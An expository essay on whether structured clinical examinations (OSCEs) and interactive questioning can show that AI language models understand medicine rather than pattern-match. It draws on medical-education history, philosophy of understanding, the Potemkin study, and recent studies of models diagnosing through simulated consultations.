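# Structured interactive examination as a test of whether AI models understand

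## From the oral examination to the multi-station clinical examination

An objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) tests practical competence by putting every candidate through the same series of short, timed encounters, called stations. Each station has its own task and marking scheme, and at many stations the candidate deals with a live person who answers questions and may ask some too. Medical schools began using the format in the late 1970s because the older method, a long oral examination on one patient, gave results that depended heavily on luck. Nursing, radiography, physiotherapy and other professions have since adopted it.

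More recently, researchers have given AI models examinations of this kind, mostly to compare them with doctors. The format might also be used to find out whether a model that gives correct answers understands the subject or only reproduces familiar patterns from its training, although nobody designed it for that purpose. The candidate may therefore be a student, a doctor or an AI model.

### The long case

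In the traditional clinical examination, the candidate spent 30 to 60 minutes with a real patient, taking a history (asking about the illness and its background) and doing a physical examination, with no examiner watching. The candidate then presented the findings to one or more examiners and answered whatever they chose to ask. Medical teachers call this the long case, and *Perceived educational impact of the medical student long case* reports that it has been used for more than 150 years. Schools often added a few short cases, each with a particular physical sign to find, and a viva voce, in which two examiners questioned the candidate for ten or fifteen minutes about a case transcript, a specimen or a set of test results.

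Each candidate usually examined a different patient, and some patients were harder than others. Marks also depended on the examiner. *The long case and its modifications*, a review by Ponnamperuma, Karunathilake and colleagues (2009), cites a 1969 Glasgow study in which different examiners gave the same candidate substantially different scores. *The long case*, by Michael, Rao and Goel (2013), cites a 1965 study that found a correlation of only 25 per cent between the marks of two examiners working independently, where zero would mean no relation. A single patient is also a narrow basis for judging a doctor, since success on one case only weakly predicts success on the next.

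Nearly all the evidence is against the long case. One Australian researcher compared six years of long-case marks in four disciplines and concluded that a single case predicted the others well enough, except for borderline students. Ponnamperuma and colleagues found no other study in favour of the long case, and they point out that this exception is a large one because borderline candidates are the people an examination has to decide about.

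Still, the long case had strengths that its critics were sorry to lose. Candidates had to defend their conclusions, and an examiner who suspected a memorised answer could keep asking questions. Alan Turing had this advantage of the viva in mind in 1950, when he proposed questioning as a test for machines. Supporters also valued the long case because candidates had to handle a real patient's problem as a whole, from the first question to the treatment plan. Michael and colleagues, writing about the training of psychiatrists, argue that clinical competence consists of this ability, and that separately tested skills do not add up to it.

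### Harden's circuit

In 1975 Ronald Harden, who had moved to Dundee to set up a centre for medical education, published an alternative with three colleagues. Their students walked round a hospital ward from station to station, spending five minutes at each. At one station they did a task, such as taking a history from a breathless patient, and at the next they answered questions on what they had found. They could not go back, so the questions could not prompt them to look for something they had missed. According to *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (2013), part one of a two-part guide for medical schools, the design was meant to keep the patient, the examiner and the marking scheme constant, so that marks would vary mainly because of differences between candidates.

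The origins of the OSCE are disputed. The guide dates the first one to Dundee in 1972, but Fergus Gleeson, who joined Harden there as a lecturer in 1975, gives a later date. He says the 1975 paper was a preliminary report on what the Dundee staff called the "structured exam". He also says part of the idea came from the "steeplechase", a histology test he had sat as a student in Dublin, in which everyone moved from seat to seat along the same row of microscopes. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, says that he coined the full name for a diploma dissertation in 1977 and shortened it a few weeks later because he was tired of writing it out in a questionnaire. Gleeson has an interest in being credited, but he does reproduce the dissertation's title page.

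By his account, the first examination under the new name was the Dundee surgery finals of June 1977. Over a hundred students went through 20 stations in one morning, on three wards at once, and sat a traditional long case in the afternoon. The version that Harden and Gleeson published in 1979 had 18 working stations and two rest stations. Each lasted four and a half minutes and was followed by a 30-second gap, so the examination took 100 minutes.

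Some examiners felt that the checklists took away their freedom, and one complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom". The format also requires many staff and a lot of preparation. The United States licensing examination, whose version had twelve fifteen-minute encounters, permanently dropped the format after the COVID-19 pandemic, but it remains routine elsewhere.

### One station, minute by minute

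Planning starts with a blueprint, a table that sets out the topics and skills the stations must sample. Typically, the skills (history taking, physical examination, practical procedures) run along one side and the medical problems along the other, and the planners spread the stations across the table to cover every important area.

A sample station from PLAB 2, a practical examination for doctors who qualified abroad and want to work in the UK, shows what then happens. In *A sample OSCE station*, published by the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers British doctors, the candidate plays a junior doctor in general practice. James Horton, aged 45, has telephoned about a pain in his head. The candidate learns nothing else beforehand and has eight minutes to assess and manage him by telephone. The timing signals below come from the second part of *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination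 (OSCE)* (Khan, Gaunt and colleagues, 2013), which describes a cycle of recorded voice commands.

At minute zero a voice announces "start preparation", and the candidate reads instructions covering their role, the setting, what has already happened and what they have to do. A minute later the voice tells them to enter. They then talk to a simulated patient, a person (or nowadays an AI model) who plays a patient from a script. People trained for the part are also called standardised patients. The script covers the patient's background, symptoms and worries, the answers to particular questions, and what the patient should not say. If the candidate never asks how the headache began, the role player may well never mention it.

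The examiner mostly sits and marks. A GMC briefing advises PLAB 2 candidates not to worry if the examiner hardly speaks, though the GMC says the examiner may play a senior doctor on the telephone, ask for the candidate's findings, or step in when a candidate is about to hurt somebody. The voice warns at minute eight that one minute is left, and at minute nine it says "move on". The candidate goes to the next door, and the role player starts again as James Horton for the next person. Many schools still ring a bell instead, which Khan and colleagues think is more confusing because candidates lose track of what each ring means.

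Examiners mark candidates in two main ways. A checklist is a list of specific actions or statements, each of which the examiner marks as done or not done. The guide's example for a chest examination has ten items, from the introduction to thanking the patient. A global rating is the examiner's overall judgement of the performance on a short scale. A candidate who works in an unusual order but does everything well may lose marks on the checklist and still earn a high rating.

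The OSCE has very little in common with the free cross-examination of the long case. To make results comparable, its designers moved most of the live exchange from the examiner to a patient with a script. An examination with both many stations and probing follow-up questions has to combine the two formats. Michael and colleagues describe a precedent, a Canadian psychiatry examination with eight to ten stations of twenty minutes each. It uses no real or simulated patients, and an examiner spends much of the time questioning the candidate directly. Of the clinical formats used to examine doctors, it is probably the easiest to give to an AI model, which cannot physically examine a patient.

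### Reliability and validity

An examination's reliability is the extent to which its scores would keep the candidates in the same order if the school ran it again with different stations and examiners. It runs from 0, where the order is pure chance, to 1, where the order would never change. Khan and colleagues accept 0.7 to 0.8 for examinations with serious consequences. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine of Australia and New Zealand "Hot Case" examination* gives 0.38 for a long case lasting one hour with two examiners, the format Australasian physicians sit. When the physicians' college used two long cases and four short cases, the figure rose to 0.71.

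Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010) report in *The assessment of professional competence* that the OSCE is as reliable or unreliable as any other method, depending on how widely it samples stations and examiners. They think its checklists and fixed scripts do not explain its better reputation. They also report that even the old-fashioned oral examination becomes reliable when a school spreads it over enough topics and examiners. Improvised questions therefore need not make an examination of an AI model unreliable, provided that many examiners ask about many topics.

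Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, so the same marks can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. A high total may show that a trainee can take a focused history in seven minutes. Michael and colleagues doubt that it shows much about how the trainee would handle the hour-long assessments that fill a psychiatrist's working day. They also worry that people who prepare for the format will pass while competent candidates fail.

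When the medical school where van der Vleuten and colleagues taught introduced OSCEs, its students immediately began to memorise the checklists. A memorised performance can be very reliable, but it is much less useful as evidence of understanding. This problem is worse when the candidate is an AI model trained on text.

### Miller's four levels

Medical educators usually classify their examinations by the four levels of competence that George Miller described in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). The levels, drawn as a pyramid, are knows, knows how, shows how and does.

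A headache can illustrate all four levels. A student who "knows" can state that a sudden, violent headache may mean bleeding around the brain. One who "knows how" can read a written case and pick the right diagnosis or the next test. To "show how", the student has to conduct the telephone call with James Horton while an examiner watches. The top level, "does", is what the same student does with real callers on an ordinary working day. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, stresses the gap between this daily practice and any artificial test, however lifelike.

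The OSCE belongs at the "shows how" level. The GMC accordingly tells candidates, in *What is the PLAB 2 exam?*, that the exam is not meant to test how well they remember and recite facts. Written papers can also test more than recall. Van der Vleuten and colleagues found that what a test measures depends more on the task than on the answer format, so a multiple-choice question about a short, realistic case can reach "knows how".

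None of the four levels is called understanding. Medical schools could do without such a level because it is hard to imagine a student who handles dozens of different patients sensibly without understanding any medicine. The dispute over AI models is whether this kind of performance shows understanding.

### A new kind of candidate

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, gradually adjusting a huge set of numbers in the program until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model builds each reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice, so the same question can get different answers. A run is one complete pass through a question, a station or a whole examination, from a fresh start. Careful researchers report several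 runs, since a good result from a single run may be luck.

The usual way to test such a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. In medicine these are often multiple-choice questions in the style of licensing examinations. A script gives the model the questions, compares each answer with the key and calculates the percentage correct. A benchmark costs little to run, gives every model the same questions and can hold thousands of them, far more than any circuit of stations. There would be little need for other tests if wide sampling were all that mattered, especially now that the best models score close to the maximum on many medical question sets.

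A model can choose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question without understanding the medicine. Suppose a question describes a patient with a stiff neck and the worst headache of his life, and offers five diagnoses. The model may work out the answer from some grasp of how blood affects the lining of the brain. It may also have seen that question, or a close copy, in its training text. Or the words "worst headache of his life" may appear next to "subarachnoid haemorrhage" in so many textbooks that the association alone is enough. The benchmark records only the chosen answer, so its results don't show which of these explanations is correct.

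James Horton's call provides less of that help. He has a pain in his head, and the telling phrase will come up only if the candidate asks the question that brings it out. A model could still have memorized the standard headache questions, much as those students memorized their checklists, and ask them in a convincing tone. Whether that would count as a failure to understand depends on how one defines understanding.

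## What understanding means, and what counts as pattern-matching

People can understand a language, a friend or why a drug failed, and these may not be the same kind of understanding. Clinical examinations mainly test the last kind, which philosophers call "understanding why". Examples include understanding why a symptom points to one disease rather than another, or why a treatment that helps most patients would harm a particular one.

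Many philosophers describe understanding as grasping how things are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Understanding* (2021) explains that knowledge, by contrast, can come in isolated pieces. Somebody can know that it is raining without knowing what causes rain or when it will stop. To understand why a cup of coffee spilled, a person has to connect the spill with something else, such as a knee that jolted the table. Such a connection often brings a feeling of insight, but the philosopher Henk de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often have it. An examiner can therefore disregard how confident a candidate sounds, which is useful when the candidate is a language model.

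### Understanding as a set of abilities

An examiner cannot observe a grasp of connections, so many philosophers look at what it enables a person to do. In a standard example, faulty wiring burns down a house. The fire marshal explains this to the owner, who tells his young daughter that the wiring was to blame. The daughter now knows the cause, but she can't say how bad wiring starts a fire or what the electrician should have done differently. The marshal and the owner can, so most people would say that they understand why the house burned down and she does not.

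The philosopher Alison Hills published an influential list of these abilities in 2016. Based on her list and later variants, an examiner can ask the candidate to explain the matter in their own words, draw consequences from it, apply it to new cases, and say what would be different if one of the facts changed.

Patients with failing kidneys should get the antibiotic gentamicin less often. A student who understands this rule can explain that the kidneys remove the drug, so it builds up when they fail and may damage the patient's hearing. She can predict that, at the usual dosing interval, a blood sample taken just before the next dose will contain too much of it. She will be careful with other drugs that the kidneys remove, including some that her lecturers never mentioned. If the examiner asks about a drug that the liver removes, she will say that the kidneys matter much less.

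In *Understanding*, Sullivan reports considerable agreement that abilities of this kind are part of understanding why. She objects only to calling them know-how, because the word suggests practical skills, and thinks they are the same mental abilities that ordinary factual knowledge involves. Both sides of this dispute could use the same examination. That dispute matters less for AI models than a point in Morita's *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* (2024), which holds that what counts is the ability someone has acquired, however they acquired it. On this view, training that consisted largely of predicting text does not disqualify a model from understanding.

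*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) sets numerical thresholds for how much ability counts as understanding. It defines a scope as a set of questions, each with a probability attached, so that common or important questions can count for more. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is called ridiculous. A candidate understands the scope if its average score over all the questions reaches a passing grade, say 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer to a randomly chosen question stays below a tiny limit, say 0.001. "I don't know" can earn a high score when it is the right answer to give.

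Unlike an ordinary pass mark, this standard limits ridiculous answers. Suppose a candidate takes an excellent history from James Horton, the PLAB 2 caller with the headache, and then orders him a pregnancy test. The candidate might lose one mark on a checklist, but most examiners would begin to doubt the rest of the performance. The limit is above zero because people who understand a subject do have odd lapses, but it is still very strict. To have a 95 per cent chance of giving no ridiculous answers in 100 questions, a candidate can give one only about once in 2,000 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the models of 2024 met the standard only in very narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities, but that verdict is too old to apply to current models.

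Checking such a low rate directly would take a huge number of questions. Explanations can reduce that number, because a child who explains how to carry a digit has in effect shown how to do thousands of sums. But this assumes that anyone who can explain a method can also use it, which may not be true of AI models.

### Shortcuts and memorised answers

In debates about AI, pattern-matching usually means giving an answer because the question resembles earlier text, without grasping why the answer is right. The term is loose, since an experienced doctor also recognises a rash by matching patterns, and a grasp of causes may itself consist of many learned patterns. An examination can show how far a candidate's ability extends beyond familiar questions, though it cannot settle what goes on inside the candidate.

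A memorised answer fits one question and may fail if that question is reworded, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham want every scope to include the natural rephrasings of its questions. A shortcut works on more questions. It is a rule that gives right answers to the usual questions for a reason unrelated to the subject. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s, was watching his questioner's posture, and he failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

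Examiners can look for shortcuts by changing something that should not matter. Science News, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, described a test of 11 language models in which reordering the multiple-choice options was enough to affect scores. A candidate who knows the diagnosis would choose it whether it was option B or option D. Those models are now old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler dependence in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their accuracy still varies with how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, although they do much better than earlier models on tasks that used to expose this weakness. A model with that tendency might do well on textbook presentations and worse on a rare disease, even when the evidence for the rare disease is just as good.

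### Competence and performance

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker says on a given occasion, including any slips. An examiner sees only performance and has to infer competence from it. That inference can be wrong, because a model can pass by using shortcuts, or fail because the form of the task hides an ability it has.

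One example is the "reversal curse". A model whose training text stated that a certain woman directed a certain film may be unable to say who directed the film. Models reverse such facts without difficulty when the facts appear in the conversation, so *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the failure to how training stores facts. An examiner who tested the model only without supplying the fact would have wrongly concluded that it did not understand that "she directed the film" and "the film was directed by her" are equivalent.

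An examiner can check for this by offering help that contains no medical information, such as letting the model answer in free text or telling it to work through the problem first. If the model then succeeds, it already had the ability and the original format hid it. If it succeeds only after a hint about the kidneys, the examiner supplied part of the understanding.

### The Potemkin study

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for models that can define a concept correctly but cannot use it. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades. In their opening example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but wrote lines that did not rhyme when it had to apply the scheme. It then recognised that the lines did not rhyme. The researchers argue that no human would give this combination of answers.

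Their theory starts with why short examinations work for people. Nobody can ask a student to classify every poem, but a few questions are enough, they say, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of systematic ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake.

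They define this formally. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each text it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F_l is the set that language models might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*. A person who gets all the keystones right must therefore have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on all of S but differs from f\* elsewhere. Each text on which it differs is a potemkin.

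Keystone questions are a valid test for models if F_l is the same set as F_h, meaning that models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. If models can also make mistakes that people don't, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about much of the rest of the subject. Medical examiners rely on the same assumption when they use a few stations to test a whole subject, but models may not find the same cases hard as students do.

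To see how often this happens, the researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They used a definition as the keystone. The seven models they tested defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts in three tasks.

In the classification task, the model judged whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and used the majority verdict of three psychologists as the answer key. In the generation task, the model wrote a new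 example under constraints, such as one about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model changed or completed an example to make it fit the concept or no longer fit it, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

The table gives the share of wrong answers among concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Task | All seven models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
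|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 40% | 23% (Claude-3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 40% | 29% (Claude-3.5) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

Llama-3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 fell between these extremes. The published figure for classification is 0.55, about twice the one in the table, because the researchers doubled the classification error rates. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so doubling gives guessing a score of 1.

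They also tested whether the models held a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or several conflicting ones. They asked nine models, including two newer reasoning models from OpenAI, to write true and false examples of every concept and then, in a separate query, to classify their own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2 per cent.

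A final experiment used no human markers. When a model had answered a benchmark question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and marked its own answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers on purpose and marked those. The marks differed from the expected ones in 31 per cent of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower limit on the true failure rate, because the test misses cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer. On this test o3-mini did no better than average, although it had been very consistent about its own examples.

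### Objections to the study

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes the assumption about people. Students memorise definitions and standard types of problem, and pass examinations without understanding much. If so, a definition is a poor keystone for humans as well. The medical students who memorised their OSCE checklists are evidence for this objection.

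Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They simulated tougher keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and then checked whether the model could answer ten further questions correctly. The results improved only modestly. But getting all ten right is hard, since a candidate who answers each question correctly nine times out of ten would manage it only about one time in three.

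The most damaging gap, also noted in the reply, is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. The study includes examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept would supposedly never make, but the researchers picked those examples for that purpose. Some of the tasks look hard for anyone, such as writing a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, that contains a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes in which no player can gain unless another loses). Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, yet Claude-3.5 made no errors when writing examples of psychological biases. This pattern may have as much to do with handling numbers as with understanding. Each model also wrote only one example per concept, so its generation rate is based on at most 32 answers.

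The reply's author suspects that the doubling served to make the numbers look bigger, and halves all of them to undo it. But the researchers had not doubled the figures for generation and editing, so the reply wrongly gives 20 per cent for two tasks that the models failed 40 per cent of the time. Even with the lower figures, the reply's author concedes that people would probably do better than the models.

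Another difficulty is that the formal definition does not distinguish an occasional slip from a real misunderstanding. A single wrong answer makes a model's interpretation differ from f\*, so one slip after correctly defining a concept is enough for potemkin understanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow for lapses, as most examiners would, but a failure rate of 40 per cent is far too high to dismiss as slips. The definition also assumes that a model has one fixed interpretation, although the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

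All seven models date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The nearest recent evidence is about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In a typical story from SimpleToM, a test of this ability, a shopper picks up a closed tin of crisps that have gone mouldy. A model may answer correctly that she does not know about the mould, then predict that she will complain to the shop instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model recognised what the characters knew in 99.4 per cent of cases but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions that required it to use that knowledge.

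The gap was much smaller on a second test, at most 8.5 percentage points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at application than at recognition. The researchers recovered part of the lost accuracy by changing how they asked the questions or ran the models, so part of the failure was one of performance. Some models therefore still have a gap between stating and using, but its size depends heavily on the test. Results from tests about poems or mouldy crisps are weak evidence about medicine.

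### Searle's objection

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no performance could prove that a computer understands. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back other characters. His replies are so convincing that the people outside take him for a native speaker, though he understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols by their shape alone, and that this can never amount to knowing what they mean. If he is right, a model could pass every OSCE and understand nothing. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up all its replies in an enormous table, raises a similar doubt.

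Some critics answer that the man is only one part of the system and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word of Chinese. Other critics question whether symbols learned from text are as disconnected from the world as he supposed. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2021 experiment by Abdou and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that matches how people perceive colours. Searle could accept that result and still say the arrangement means nothing to the model.

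Leyton-Brown and Shoham reject the question, following the pragmatist Charles Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing consists entirely of our idea of its practical effects. On this view, if two candidates would answer every possible question equally well, there is no further fact about which of them really understands. Anybody who shares Searle's intuition about the Chinese room will find this unconvincing, because the argument assumes what Searle denies.

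An examination can certify abilities whether or not Searle is right. When a medical school passes a student, it certifies that she can do certain things, such as explain a diagnosis and adapt a treatment to an unusual patient. It certifies nothing about her inner life, and passing an AI model would likewise certify only abilities. Examiners have more reason to worry about an objection from Potts and colleagues, whom Leyton-Brown and Shoham cite as opponents. They object that tests are fallible and easy to manipulate. A candidate who has learned to beat the test may lack the abilities that the score is meant to measure.

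### The student who cannot explain the rule

Suppose a student always spaces out gentamicin doses correctly when a patient's kidneys are failing, but when the examiner asks why, he can only say that this is how it is done. Does he understand the rule?

On the ability account, he lacks at least one of the four abilities, so he knows how to dose the drug without fully understanding why. The examiner can learn more by asking him about a drug that the liver removes. If he spaces out those doses too, he was following a habit. If he treats that drug differently and also handles other unfamiliar drugs correctly, he is responding to the reason for the rule and may just be unable to put it into words.

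Under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, whether he understands depends on the scope. He does if the scope contains only dosing decisions, but may well not if it also contains many questions about reasons. The people who write the blueprint would in effect decide whether he understands. The Potemkin framework fits his case less well. He cannot give the explanation that serves as the keystone, so he can't have potemkin understanding. But an interpretation, as Mancoridis and colleagues define it, only sorts texts into valid and invalid ones. If he would recognise the right explanation on seeing it, his interpretation might be perfect, and under the framework he would then have complete understanding.

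Most people are in this student's position with their native language, which they speak correctly without being able to state its rules. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures a similar difference in language models and calls it the "inarticulate gap". It compares the grammatical knowledge implicit in the probabilities a model gives to sentences with the model's answers to direct questions about grammar. The paper tested Google's Gemma 3 models before any training to follow instructions. In the languages with the most training text, the smallest model did 47 percentage points worse on the direct questions, and the largest did 7 points worse. The small model's poor answers are therefore weak evidence of how much grammar it has absorbed, and an examiner who relied on explanations alone would underrate it.

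It makes sense to mark application and explanation separately for both the student and the model. A combined total could give this student the same mark as one who explains the kidneys well but gets the dose wrong.

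## What follow-up questions can show that fixed questions cannot

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared his proposed test for machines with the oral examination. He wrote that examiners use a viva voce to find out whether somebody really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He was answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of thoughts and feelings.

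Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine that had written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner gets the machine to agree that Mr Pickwick reminds it of Christmas, then points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A written exam could have included the question about spring, but the examiner thought to ask about Mr Pickwick only because of what the machine had just said.

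### From good answers to understanding

Turing did not spell out why such an exchange should convince anybody, but the reasoning seems to be this:

1. A candidate can memorise answers to only a limited set of questions.
2. If the examiner makes up each question in response to the last answer, the questions soon leave that set.
3. The examiner can recognise a bad answer.
4. A long run of good answers is therefore evidence that the candidate is not reciting.

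Ned Block challenged the first premise in 1981 by imagining a lookup machine that, he thought, would have the intelligence of a toaster. Its programmers store every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that began the same way and gives the next line. It can answer follow-up questions because the stored conversations include them.

If an examiner can say any of b sensible things at each turn, the table needs about bⁿ entries to cover n turns. With 1,000 possibilities a turn, 27 turns need 10⁸¹ entries, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block knew that nobody could build such a table. He wanted to show that intelligence and good conversation are different things, and for that the machine only has to be imaginable. An examiner can set it aside because examiners test only machines that exist.

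In 2007 Stuart Shieber replied to the objection that a machine could pass Turing's test using stored answers. He treated the test as an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a questioner checks the claims of a powerful but possibly dishonest partner by asking unpredictable questions. The partner may answer any one question by luck, but its chance of bluffing through all of them falls quickly as the number of questions grows. If a candidate has stored answers to 90 per cent of the questions an examiner might ask, and the questions are independent, it has a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 questions and a 1.5 per cent chance of getting through 40. Shieber gave up logical certainty, but he could argue that a machine that passes a long enough test almost certainly has a general ability to answer, since no physical store could hold all the replies.

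His argument is convincing against lookup tables but weaker against language models, which can answer new questions by using patterns learned from others. Some of those patterns are shortcuts that need very little storage. Questions on one topic are also not independent, so a candidate who has learned a chapter on headaches may answer 20 questions about headaches correctly. To expose a shortcut, the examiner has to guess what it might be and find a case where it gives the wrong answer.

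Plain memorisation still inflates some scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on a well-known benchmark fell when researchers reworded the questions, and fell most in the subjects whose questions had leaked most widely online. Rewording catches word-for-word recall, but detecting looser kinds of memory requires new material. Not all benchmarks show this problem. For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, researchers gave three leading models the first 35 per cent of long examination questions and asked them to continue. They found no strong sign that the models knew the rest, but this is only mildly reassuring because the models often did not attempt a faithful continuation.

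The third premise depends on the examiner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* reports that a simple program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and that Eugene Goostman fooled a third in 2014. Both trials were very small. The entry also notes that Turing's examiner knows one of the two parties is a machine and is trying to catch it, which makes the test much harder to pass than a friendly chat. Medical examiners who mostly sit silently and mark do not challenge candidates in this way.

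Daniel Dennett defended short tests in 1985 with his "quick-probe assumption" that nothing could pass Turing's test without being able to do countless other intelligent things. He compared it to calling a city great if, on a random day, one can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish, because any city that offers all of these will offer much more. Dennett admitted that a small town could cheat by hiring musicians, players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt, but he could not think why it would bother. The makers of AI models have a reason to, because high scores sell models. The Potemkin study is also evidence against applying Dennett's assumption to definitions, because the models it tested defined concepts correctly and then misused them.

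### The same cases as text and as conversation

Several medical experiments have given models the same cases twice, once as a complete written description and once as a conversation. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 cases, most from questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. In the conversations, the model being tested played the doctor and a second model played the patient. The researchers also tested the model with only the patient's opening statement, and with a summary of the conversation it had just held. The table shows how often GPT-4 made the right diagnosis.

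| What GPT-4 received | With four answer choices | Without choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Patient's opening statement only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| Summary of its conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

GPT-4 scored about 20 points lower in conversation, with or without answer choices. Removing the answer choices lowered its score even more. Summarizing the conversation helped a little, so GPT-4 had some trouble combining facts scattered over many turns, but mostly the facts were missing. Some of the time this was due to its instructions, which were to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family, while a written case may also include a doctor's examination findings.

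GPT-4 is now very old. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) is a much newer experiment that also lets the candidate order examinations and tests. It turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into encounters modelled on an OSCE. The candidate starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It then has up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient, request tests and give a final diagnosis. If the real doctors did a requested test, the candidate gets the real result. In the comparison condition, the same model receives the patient's whole script and every result at once.

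All seven models did worse in the encounter, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points, counting partly correct diagnoses as successes. To find out why, the researchers took transcripts from GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, removed its diagnoses and asked the other models to finish the cases.

| Model | Full case | Own encounter | GLM's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
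| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Ravenda and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from failing to gather evidence. This looks right for the three weakest models, since better questions recovered about two thirds of the loss or more. Asking more questions was no substitute for asking better ones, since GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 both used nearly all their turns but finished more than 20 points apart.

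The case is less clear for GPT-6 Luna, which recovered only a quarter of its loss. GLM may have missed findings that Luna needed, or Luna may handle a long conversation less well than an orderly record. Nobody tested this by turning GLM's transcripts into summaries. Memorisation is another possible explanation, because the reports go back to 1992 and a model that saw one in training would recognise it more easily from the full text than from a patient's answers. The researchers suggest checking the results by publication date but have not done so, nor have they tested larger reasoning models.

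*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,387 cases and found that their accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower when they had to gather information through a consultation than when they were given the complete record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 63.5 to 24.7 per cent. The models' questions were nearly always relevant, but they uncovered only 10 to 37 per cent of the items in the record, and most models usually stopped before using all 20 turns. *AutoMedic* (2025) also found lower accuracy in conversation for every model it tested, across six sets of medical questions.

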